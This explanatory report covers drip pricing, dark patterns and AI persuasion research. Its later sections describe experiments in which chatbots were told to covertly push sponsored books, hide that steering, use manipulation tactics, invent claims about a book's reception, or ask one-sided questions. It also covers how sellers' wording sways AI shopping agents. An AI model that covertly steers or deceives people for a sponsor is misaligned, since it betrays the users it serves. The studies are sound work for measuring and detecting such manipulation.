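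In Conlon's formula, the buyer's default is $8 rather than zero. As with the hotel fee, she makes the same choice whether she never knew the charge or forgot it, so the experiment shows that hiding a high charge is profitable but not that inattention is the reason.

Bidders sometimes do account for shipping fees. *Do bidders compensate for shipping fees in online auctions?* covers 530 eBay auctions of computer monitors and 242 of old silver dollars. Winning bids for monitors were much lower when shipping fees were higher, but winning bids for coins didn't vary with the fee. Perhaps shipping a monitor costs enough for buyers to think about it. But sellers set their own fees, so auctions with high and low fees may have differed in other ways.

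### Ticket fees at the checkout

The largest experiment on hidden fees took place on StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports matches. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that the site showed full prices upfront until August 2015. Then, for about ten days, it hid the buyer's fee of about 15% until checkout for a random half of its American visitors. Several million people took part. Drip pricing, which means showing a low headline price and adding compulsory fees later, had large effects at every stage of the purchase.

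| Measure | Fees shown at checkout, compared with fees shown upfront |
|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor clicked on a ticket | +19% |
| Chance of buying after reaching the checkout | −45% |
| Chance of buying at least once during the experiment | +14% |
| Average spending per buyer | +5% |
| Revenue per visitor | +21% |

The first three rows are consistent only if many more people reached the checkout when the fee was shown later. For every 100 people in the upfront group who reached it, about 33 bought. The other group had 14% more buyers, or about 38, but only 18.5% of those who reached the checkout bought, so roughly 200 must have reached it. Most of the extra 100 left when they saw the fee, but about five bought.

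Buyers who saw the fee late also chose better seats, more often in the first few rows. The 5% rise in spending probably understates this shift, because the extra buyers drip pricing brought in were likely those least willing to pay for a good seat. In an earlier StubHub experiment with 99 soccer matches, fans were also about 12% less likely to buy tickets to the 33 matches whose prices included the fee from the start, though the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.076).

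Everyone who bought a ticket knew about the fee, because the full price was on the screen before they paid. Ignorance or inattention can explain why so many people reached the checkout, but something else must have kept some of them there. One possibility is the effort of starting again, since a buyer who rejected her first ticket had to work out the fee on each alternative or take it to the checkout to see the total. Fewer than a quarter of the people who were shown the fee at checkout went back to look for other seats. Buyers may also have thought of the ticket as theirs by then and not wanted to lose it.

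In laboratory research on optional extras, Santana, Dallas and Morwitz found the same reluctance (*Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing*). When sellers revealed the extras late, people more often picked the option with the lower starting price, even when it ended up costing more. Many kept it after seeing the total and getting a chance to switch, although they were less satisfied.

A similar experiment at a German cinema chain had a different result. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter followed more than 34,000 online customers, some of whom saw the surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. As on StubHub, hiding the surcharge led more people to start a purchase and more to abandon one, but at the cinema the two effects cancelled out. The researchers argued that drip pricing does little online because leaving a page is so easy, but Blake and colleagues point out that leaving StubHub is just as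 easy. A StubHub buyer who leaves has already compared dozens of seats, though, whereas someone who wants to see a particular film has nothing to search for again. This difference in effort could explain the results, but the surcharges and the customers differed too.

These results also help in interpreting the sceptics' figures, because an effect that is tiny by the standards of psychology can still raise a company's revenue by a fifth. StubHub doesn't disclose the share of visitors who buy, but if it were 5%, a 14% increase would take it to 5.7%. That is a Cohen's d of only about 0.03, less than a third of the effect of gain and loss wording in persuasive messages.

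### Computers designed to persuade

StubHub's designers could measure the effect of moving one number from one page to another. Researchers were studying how such designs affect people before the site existed. The psychologist B. J. Fogg set up a laboratory at Stanford University in the late 1990s to study how computers can be used to persuade people, and his book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) helped to establish the field. One of his examples is a roadside trailer that measures the speed of approaching cars and displays it in large figures. Drivers can already see their speed on the dashboard, so the trailer works largely by directing their attention to it at the right moment.

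Fogg later proposed that people act when they have the motivation, the ability and a prompt at the same time. The roadside trailer is a prompt. A website can also change behaviour through ability, by making one choice quick and another slow. Fogg's definition of persuasion excluded coercion and deception, but designers willing to coerce or deceive can use the same techniques. In 2010 the British designer Harry Brignull began collecting examples of interfaces that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make, and called them dark patterns.

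Arunesh Mathur and colleagues published the first large count of dark patterns, *Dark Patterns at Scale*, in 2019. Their software visited about 11,000 shopping websites and 53,000 product pages. It found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites (about 11%). The table gives their counts for seven types, sorted here by how each mainly works.

| Dark pattern | Main mechanism | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
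| One option made more prominent than another | Attention | 25 |
| Costs revealed late | Attention if the buyer knew of the cost, ignorance if not | 5 |
| Countdown timer | Attention if the deadline is real, falsehood if not | 393 |
| "Only 2 left" | Information if true, falsehood if not | 632 |
| A button that shames people for declining | Emotion | 169 |
| Subscription that is hard to cancel | Obstruction | 31 |
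| Trick question | Falsehood, since the user misunderstands what she is agreeing to | 9 |

A countdown timer may show a real deadline or a fake one, and a shopper can't tell which by looking at it. Mathur and colleagues checked what happened when the timers ran out or the page reloaded, and judged 157 of the 393 deceptive. Those timers mislead shoppers about the deadline, which is a bigger problem than drawing too much attention to a real one.

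The counts are a poor guide to how common each design is today. They are seven years old, and the software recognised patterns mainly by their text, so it would have missed many that rely on colour or layout. In 2024, people working for an international network of consumer protection agencies examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one from 2019, because the agencies looked at a different kind of seller and used a broader method.

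### Which designs work

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how dark patterns affected a representative sample of Americans. After a survey about privacy, the researchers told participants that they had been signed up for an identity theft protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged anyone.

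One group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw a mild design, in which the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". To decline, people had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data. This design raised acceptance to 25.8%. A third group saw an aggressive design, in which people who tried to decline had to sit through several screens of warnings, each lasting at least ten seconds, and then answer a confusing final question. In this group, 41.9% accepted.

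Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a company could use the mild one without losing much goodwill. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design. Since each design combined several tricks, the percentages don't show how much each trick contributed.

A second experiment tested the tricks separately. Hiding information in less noticeable text, asking trick questions and making it harder to decline all worked well. Loaded wording and claims that other people had signed up had moderate effects. Messages urging people to act immediately had no detectable effect, although timers, time limits and warnings about stock or demand made up almost two thirds of the cases in Mathur and colleagues' count. Websites may use these messages out of habit, or urgency may work better for a hotel room that could sell out than for an insurance-like plan that can't.

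The most effective designs in this experiment work only partly by shifting attention. Someone who misses the price in small print doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and someone who misreads a trick question is mistaken about what she answered.

A more recent field experiment separates obstruction from visual prominence. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied the banners that ask permission to track visitors with cookies. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension, which replaced the banners on thousands of websites with one of six designs and enforced each person's choice where it could. Participants visited some sites as instructed and browsed as usual for a week.

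A neutral banner offered "accept all", "reject all" and "settings", and during ordinary browsing people chose to accept 61% of the time. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the banner.

| Change to the banner | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Reject all" moved behind an extra click | Rejections fell by 17.8% on assigned sites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing |
| "Accept all" moved to the top of the list | Acceptances rose by 3.8% at most |
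| The other options greyed out | Acceptances rose by less than 2% |

Colour and position had little effect when all three options were on the screen. This resembles the snack experiment, in which attention biased choices only half as much when both foods stayed visible. Hiding the "reject" button had a larger effect, but it both adds a click and takes the option out of sight, so a person in a hurry may not think of it. The experiment can't show which of these matters more. Website operators seem to know that the combination works, since Farronato and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 78.5% of cookie banners obstructed some choice.

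Accepting or rejecting cookies is a low-stakes decision that people have made hundreds of times, so prominence could matter more for an unfamiliar purchase with many options. But a designer who can only change the colour of a button should expect a much smaller gain than StubHub got by changing where it showed its fee.

### Does experience protect buyers?

Hidden fees can keep working even after customers have had a chance to learn about them. On StubHub, showing the fee late led even the most experienced visitors to buy more, though the effect was somewhat smaller than among new visitors. Revenue rose by 21.5% among new visitors and by 15.1% among people who had visited at least ten times, who made up 6% of the total. That difference could easily be due to chance. The share of people who bought rose by 15.3% and 10.2% respectively, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant.

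These groups may differ in other ways, such as income. A better test came in September 2015, when StubHub began showing the fee late to everyone. Some buyers had already been seeing the late fee for ten days in the experiment, and for others it was new. If the first group had learned to allow for the fee, they should have spent less per purchase than the second. Blake and colleagues found no difference between them over the following three months. The late fee didn't drive buyers away either, since those who had seen it during the experiment were slightly more likely than the others to buy again within a year. Competition also gives StubHub little reason to show the fee earlier, for the reasons Gabaix and Laibson gave.

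American shoppers have far more practice with sales tax than with ticket fees, yet in the beer data they still underreact three years after a tax change. Chetty and colleagues point out that this costs them very little. A shopper might spend $1,000 on goods with a 10% sales tax when she would buy 10% less if she took the tax into account. By ignoring it, she buys about $100 too much. The first of those extra items are worth almost what she pays for them and the last are worth about 10% less, so she loses an average of 5% on the $100, or $5. The loss grows with the square of the tax, so a 15% fee would cost her about $11. StubHub can therefore earn a fifth more from its visitors while each of them has little reason to be more careful.

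Wanting to avoid dark patterns may not be enough either. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues address the argument that motivated consumers will look after themselves. They built several dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site and told participants to choose the most private settings they could. The participants understood the task, but designs that obstructed or confused them still led many to give up information. Since the participants were trying to find the private options, the designs can't have worked by making them care less about privacy.

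Practice helps most when people find out they were wrong, as the students in Leong's cup game did after each bad guess. People who misunderstand a cookie banner get no such feedback. In Farronato and colleagues' survey, 52.2% of participants thought closing a banner without choosing meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Closing the banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing.

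Farronato and colleagues estimate that banners that showed all the options clearly and kept acceptance as the default would be worth about $0.60 a week to each user compared with current American practice. Making sure people knew what closing a banner does would add $0.20. Letting them choose once for the whole browser would add another $3.70, mostly because a person visits about 53 websites a week and spends around seven seconds on each banner. In a May 2026 version of the paper, the browser setting has a smaller advantage and is worth two and a half times as much as a ban on manipulative banners.

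## Do chatbots persuade by directing attention?

A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, whereas a cookie banner shows everyone the same few buttons. The chatbot can direct attention throughout a conversation by mentioning some options and not others, dwelling on some of their features, and ending replies with questions that set the next topic. It can also supply facts the person didn't know, or invent some, and most experiments let it do all of these at once.

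### Secretly sponsored books

The experiment closest to ordinary shopping is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and told them they would receive it. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and the rest talked to a chatbot that listed them first. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

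Some chatbots described every book neutrally. Others were told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Some of these persuading chatbots came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels for the shopper, while others were told to hide what they were doing. Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The last column shows how many of the books they named were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

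| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, so conversation alone did not explain those choices. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the share of people choosing sponsored books was more than double the share with the neutral chatbot, and the five models did not differ significantly. The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but that difference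 could be due to chance.

Because the sponsored books were picked at random, the best match for a given reader would be sponsored only about one time in five. If 61% of people chose a sponsored book, at least 41% must have passed over a better match among the books they saw. Yet they didn't seem to value their choices any less. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant.

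Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. The test is weak because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so few can have cared much which book they got, and nobody had read the books yet. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time.

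### What the models did to rival books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' sales techniques into 11 types and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of their rivals. Models told to persuade were 96 percentage points more likely to use superlatives or emotional language about a sponsored book than about its rivals. They used such language in nearly every conversation, so there was too little variation to show whether it affected people's choices. Three other techniques did predict what people chose.

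| Technique | Difference in use when told to persuade (points) | Difference when also told to hide it (points) | Estimated link with choosing a sponsored book (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about rivals | 55 | 38 | 20.9 |
| Flat, brief descriptions of rivals | 42 | 8 | 18.9 |
| Tying the sponsored book to the reader's tastes | 65 | 33 | 11.8 |

The last column compares a conversation in which the model used the technique on only one kind of book with one in which it treated both kinds alike. The two strongest predictors are both techniques that make the alternatives less attractive. Models told to persuade also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival, which gave shoppers much more to consider about the sponsored book.

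The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to hide the persuasion, which helps show how much these techniques might matter. The instruction reduced the difference in flat descriptions by 34 points. Based on the table, that would lower the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 6 points (0.34 × 18.9), and the 17-point change in caveats would lower it by about 4 (0.17 × 20.9). Together, these would account for about half of the 20.5-point drop in the persuasion's effect when it was hidden.

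This calculation treats the links in the last column as causes, but they are only correlations. The models wrote their descriptions of the books as the conversation went on. If a reader had already begun to like the sponsored book, the model might have described the others in less detail, and her preference would then have caused the flat descriptions. Gaze studies have the same problem of reverse causation.

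Even if flat descriptions did change people's choices, they may not have done so through attention alone. A dull sentence about a novel only makes its merits less prominent to a reader who already knows them, but a reader who has never heard of the book doesn't learn what they are. She may also take the chatbot's lack of enthusiasm as implicit advice to choose something else, when the description was flat only because another book was sponsored.

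The models also changed what people believed. They made plausible claims about a book's reception that the catalogue didn't support, and did so 43 percentage points more often for sponsored books. Outright false claims were rarer, and the difference between sponsored and other books was 3 percentage points. The researchers had asked people not to look the books up elsewhere, so few would have discovered either kind of claim. The experiment would come much closer to measuring the effect of emphasis if it displayed the full catalogue entry for every book beside the chatbot's reply.

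### Noticing the steering

Only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot openly tried to persuade them reported any bias. Of the books named by the people who did, 80.1% were sponsored, so the main difficulty was suspecting the chatbot at all.

People were more suspicious in an earlier experiment with only two products. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people learn about both products from a GPT-4 shopping assistant that secretly favoured one. About 61% of participants noticed the steering, despite the paper's title. Reversing which product the assistant favoured would have changed the choices of about 36% of participants. The effect was stronger among people who hadn't noticed the steering, but it was also significant among those who had.

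The researchers had told the assistant not to lie, but it could still disclose facts selectively. Since people learned about the products through the conversation, they wouldn't have known about any drawback the assistant left out. The purchase was also hypothetical, so a wrong choice had no real consequences.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave people more information at the start. Their 233 participants read a description of a situation and four possible responses, then rated all four before talking to a chatbot. Some situations involved a purchase, such as a fitness tracker. One option suited the buyer's stated needs and budget, and the others were bad in different ways. One of the bad options had a low initial price but required a subscription that would eventually put the buyer over budget. Other situations were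 personal, such as a conflict with a close friend.

One version of the chatbot, which used GPT-4o, tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular bad option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option after the conversation.

| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
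|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Personal situations | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, which would make the effect somewhat smaller but still large.

Sabour and colleagues classified the replies of the chatbot that had the list of tactics. In conversations about purchases, 23.1% of its replies used diversion and 3.9% used fabricated information, which suggests that it directed attention much more often than it invented facts. But the chatbot without the list was just as effective, so the tactics on the list may not explain the result. A chatbot could also describe an option misleadingly without inventing anything.

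In the purchase conversations, 13.2% of people whose chatbot had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, as did 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics. Most people in both groups still called the chatbot helpful. The tactics thus made people more suspicious of the chatbot without clearly making it more effective.

### Facts and political opinions

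Facts play a larger role in political experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. The models argued for an assigned position, and the researchers varied the strategy the models were told to use.

A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Instructing it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight strategies. Moral reframing, the strategy closest to emphasis framing, presents an issue in terms of values the listener already holds. It did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased the effect by less than a point.

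On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

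*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI. The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and roughly their reply length. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. People also said that they had learned less and that the arguments were weaker. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell only about half as much.

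This is good evidence that the amount of content matters, but it doesn't show that the content has to be new. A claim that hospital waiting lists are long counts as one checkable claim whether or not the listener already knew it. Reminders like Conlon's can work too. A conversation with 37 claims on one side of an issue also keeps the listener's attention on that side for a long time.

Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little. A long list might also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, which would be close to finding the right consideration to stress. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would work even if they took in hardly any of the claims.

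With conspiracy theories, it is clearer that much of the persuasion came from false information. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI models could talk people into believing conspiracy theories, but were far less effective when told to give only accurate information. These models could still choose which truths to stress, but that evidently did not make up for the loss of false claims. Stressing selected truths may work better for selling books, because most books have some real merits, while few true facts support a conspiracy theory.

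### From opinions to actions

Supplying facts seems to matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average.

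Telling the chatbot to use facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. How much people said they learned from a strategy strongly predicted how much it changed their opinions, but not how many of them signed.

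The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. They didn't need convincing, and may only have needed someone to bring the petition to their attention and ask. Such a request resembles a reminder, or one of Fogg's prompts. But a direct request also creates some social pressure, and the chatbot made signing easier by explaining the next step, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

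The two lines of research may seem to disagree because choosing a book is closer to signing a petition than to reporting an opinion. In the bookshop, models used less analytical language about the sponsored books than about the others. Facts can also lead people to act, which the political results don't rule out. In another experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

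### Attempts to hold the facts fixed

Two studies tried to vary how a chatbot presented an issue while giving everyone the same facts. In the first, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. One was neutral, and the other two appealed to fiscal responsibility, one to argue for a smaller budget and the other for a larger one. Participants rated their preferred level of defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after the discussion.

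| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| Argued for less | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for more | +0.18 |

Only the chatbot that argued for more spending differed significantly from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues say that all three gave the same accurate facts, but the instructions they published contain no list of facts, only directions for two chatbots to persuade the user and the third to stay balanced. A chatbot arguing for a bigger budget would naturally mention different facts from one arguing for cuts, so the result can't be attributed to framing alone. The study also lost a third of its recruits to dropout or exclusion.

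The paper also reports that some people reacted against a chatbot whose values they didn't share. After talking to the chatbot that argued for less defence spending, 34% of conservatives wanted more, compared with 26% of those who talked to the neutral chatbot. Each group had 35 people, so the difference was three people.

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the second study, controlled the facts better by giving every chatbot the same figures about packaging and recycling. Four of the chatbots appeared on screen as talking characters: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. A fifth used only text, and a sixth group of participants had no conversation. The 576 participants chose between pairs of products on a screen before and after this stage, but didn't buy anything.

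All four talking characters led people to choose more sustainable products. Their advantage over the text chatbot was almost identical to their advantage over no conversation, so the text chatbot seems to have had almost no effect on these choices, even though it had access to the same figures.

Comparing the characters gives evidence against emphasis as the explanation for this result. The whale talked about its home and its pod, Thunberg's character appealed to moral consistency, and the unnamed woman had no special angle. Although these are very different ways to frame the same facts, the four characters did not differ significantly in their effect on choices. With fewer than 100 people in each group on average, the study could have missed moderate differences. The combination of a voice and a visible character clearly mattered, and it may have held people's attention better, made the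 request feel more personal, or both.

### Asking one-sided questions

A shopping assistant can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this in a simulation. One AI model, GPT-6 Sol, asked a simulated shopper a single question about what mattered more to her. A separate recommender then chose a product using her honest answer and accurate scores for every product. The recommender had no information about which product was sponsored.

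One example involves two pairs of headphones. In the table, "sound" is this report's label for the first feature, which the example doesn't name. The last two columns show how much each feature matters to two shoppers with different tastes.

| Feature | Headphones A | Headphones B (sponsored) | Importance to Ann | Importance to Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 | 4 | 68% | 22% |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 22% | 68% |
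| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 10% | 10% |

A neutral assistant would ask whether sound or comfort matters more, since the headphones differ in those two features. An assistant working for the maker of B can instead ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Ann and Beth both truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender picks B for both. After a small adjustment for price, B is worth 0.80 to Beth and A 0.53, so B is the right choice for her. But A is worth 0.76 to Ann and B only 0.52, so she gets the wrong headphones.

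Nobody said anything false, and the recommender made sensible use of what it knew. The question directed attention to the sponsor's strength and kept the rival's strength out of the conversation. Ann loses out because the recommender knows too little about her; her tastes, and so her attention weights, never change. With a real shopper, the question might also make comfort seem more important, which would increase the effect.

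Li ran 40 such cases. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of them after neutral questions and in 70% after questions designed to omit the rival's best feature. The one-sided questions made 12 of the 40 choices worse and none better. But a milder instruction changed none of the choices. It told the model to remain helpful and that the platform would benefit from selling the sponsored product. In 39 of those 40 cases, the model still asked about both features that mattered.

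Every product had just two options, each with one strength. A real customer could say without being asked that she cares about sound, and a longer conversation would give her more chances to do so. The simulation shows that a one-sided question can be enough to change a recommendation, but not how often this would work on people.

### Summaries that change the tone

AI models can also change emphasis without being told to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases on average.

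Few of these changes turned praise into criticism or the reverse. In the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. With GPT-3.5, for example, 11.3% of summaries moved from positive or negative to neutral, and only 3.1% moved the other way. About 6% of all the summaries followed the beginning of the text noticeably more closely than the middle, so they could leave out a complaint halfway through a review.

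These figures come from small or old models, and some of the changes may be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman to support their assumption that a change of tone affects readers, but don't test it. Summaries that make every review more neutral might not affect which product a shopper prefers. The risk is greater when summaries soften one product's reviews more than its rival's.

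### Advertising and tests for manipulation

Companies have begun to put advertising into AI products. Salvi and colleagues cite the ads Google began placing in its AI search summaries in 2024 and OpenAI's tests of ads in ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". They also cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with the help of AI in December 2025.

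Whether the advertiser can influence the reply itself matters most. An advertisement that stays separate from the reply is closer to the neutral chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, which made little difference. An instruction to favour the sponsor within the reply had a much larger effect. The bookshop experiment shows what such an instruction could do, but it doesn't show that any company has given one. Li's result with a milder instruction suggests that telling a model about a commercial interest doesn't necessarily make it favour the sponsor, although that result comes from one model and a very simple task.

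The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, helped develop one way of measuring persuasion. Its researchers co-wrote all three Hackenburg studies, which randomly assigned people to a persuasive or neutral conversation and compared the results. This method measures a model's total influence, but a model could score highly by teaching people useful facts, misleading them or directing their attention.

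Checking the final recommendation isn't enough either, so a test for directed attention has to examine what the conversation left out. Li asked another AI model to judge 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions, and it found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, even though five were substantially worse for the shopper than the best option. When the model judged whether the question had covered the important trade-off, it marked all 20 as failures.

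The most direct test is to change the sponsor and keep everything else the same. If a model describes a book warmly when that book is sponsored and flatly when a rival book is sponsored, the book's merits can't explain the difference. Both the bookshop experiment and Li's simulation used this method. It works even when every sentence is true, but the tester must be able to set the sponsor and read the conversations, and outside researchers usually can't do either on a commercial chatbot.

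## Can an AI model's own choices be steered by emphasis?

Personal agents now shop and pay on their users' behalf, so a seller may be trying to shift the focus of an AI model rather than a person. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models shop in a simulated web store. Each model received the user's request and the text of the part of the page in view. It wrote out reasoning and notes, then clicked, scrolled or typed, and received the text of the next view, repeating these steps until it put a product in the cart. Such an agent receives both the seller's descriptions and the user's request as text, and has to work out which sentences should affect its choice.

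Language models also contain an attention mechanism, which calculates how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes text. The resulting numbers, called attention weights, don't measure how much each factor counts in a choice. A model may draw heavily on the word "packaging" to understand a review and still choose entirely by price. Almost all the evidence on steering models comes from their choices, so it concerns how much a factor counts in the decision rather than what happens inside the network.

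### Reviews that bear on nothing the buyer asked for

Suppose a buyer wants the cheapest charger that supplies at least 65 watts, has two USB ports and an Australian plug, and costs no more than A$60. Charger A costs A$49 and meets every requirement. Charger B costs A$44 but supplies only 60 watts, so A is the right choice. The model then reads three reviews praising B's neat packaging, clear labels and polite customer service.

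*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, September 2026) reports results from 24 product-choice tasks on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Without reviews, the models had a 9.09% chance of picking the wrong product. That chance rose to an average of 19.91% when reviews praised the wrong product or criticised the right one.

| Reviews the model read | Change in the chance of picking the wrong product (percentage points) |
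|---|---|
| Praise for the right product | +0.15 |
| Criticism of the right product | +2.40 |
| Praise for the wrong product | +19.24 |
| Criticism of the wrong product | +17.10 |

Moving the reviews from the right product to the wrong one raised the chance of a mistake by 16.89 points. Changing criticism to praise raised the reviewed product's chance of being chosen by only 2.19 points. Complaints about charger B made the models more likely to choose it, almost as much as compliments did, which suggests that being mentioned mattered much more than what the reviews said.

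Being mentioned can't be the whole explanation, because reviews of the right product didn't make the models choose it more often. With mistakes at only 9%, the models had little room to improve, but an equally strong push towards the right product, in odds terms, would have cut mistakes to about 3%. Instead, they rose slightly. Perhaps any extra text makes these models apply the buyer's rule less reliably, and this cancelled out the benefit of being mentioned. The experiment didn't include reviews of an unrelated product, which would have tested this.

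The models may also have treated the reviews as a sign that the buyer was interested in charger B, since the reviews came in a message from the user. A human assistant might draw the same conclusion. That would be information leakage, though a poor reason to buy a charger that fails the buyer's own test. Researchers could test this explanation by warning the models that the reviewed product was picked at random, as Conlon did with his messages.

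The models in this test had to answer immediately, and more reasoning might have helped them. But reasoning didn't help in another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where models read about other organisations' successes or failures and then made workplace decisions. With reasoning switched on, one model's response to the success stories grew from 31 points to 55. This experiment is weaker evidence about emphasis, because reading that new procedures often work elsewhere gives at least a slight reason to be less cautious.

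Instructing models to critically evaluate outside information reduced the effect of failure stories by about 37%, but it didn't reduce the effect of success stories. It also made the models more cautious when they had read no story. Zheng and colleagues suggest having an agent gather the relevant facts, then make the final decision in a new session containing only those facts and the buyer's requirements. They haven't tested this approach, which human shoppers can't use because they can't choose to forget a review they have read.

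### What one sentence is worth

Sellers can also add a sentence to their own product's description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of such sentences in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the percentage price increase that each sentence could offset when GPT-4o shopped for headphones.

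| Sentence added | What it tells the buyer | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommended by audio experts." | Experts approve of it | 19.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | Many people bought it | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | Nothing that favours the product | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | Supply is short | 1.6% |
| A vacuous claim | Nothing | 1.1% |
| "A popular choice." | Very little | 0.7% |

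When the prices were equal, GPT-4o nearly always chose the product with the added sentence, whether that sentence was neutral or claimed 10,000 customers. A sentence with almost no information can therefore break a tie, but a price difference of about 2% outweighs it. On a $130 pair of headphones, that is less than $3, whereas it takes about $17 to outweigh the claim about customers.

GPT-4o also responded to whether a claim was relevant. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. These figures measure how much a seller could gain by making the claim, whether or not it was true. They aren't evidence that the model made a mistake, because a careful shopper might also pay more for something experts recommend.

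These results are compatible with the large effect that irrelevant reviews had on the charger choices. The price method measures only the point at which a product's share falls to half, so a sentence can have almost no value by this measure and still cause many mistakes. The reviews raised the wrong product's chances from 9% to about 27%, which means the models still usually chose correctly.

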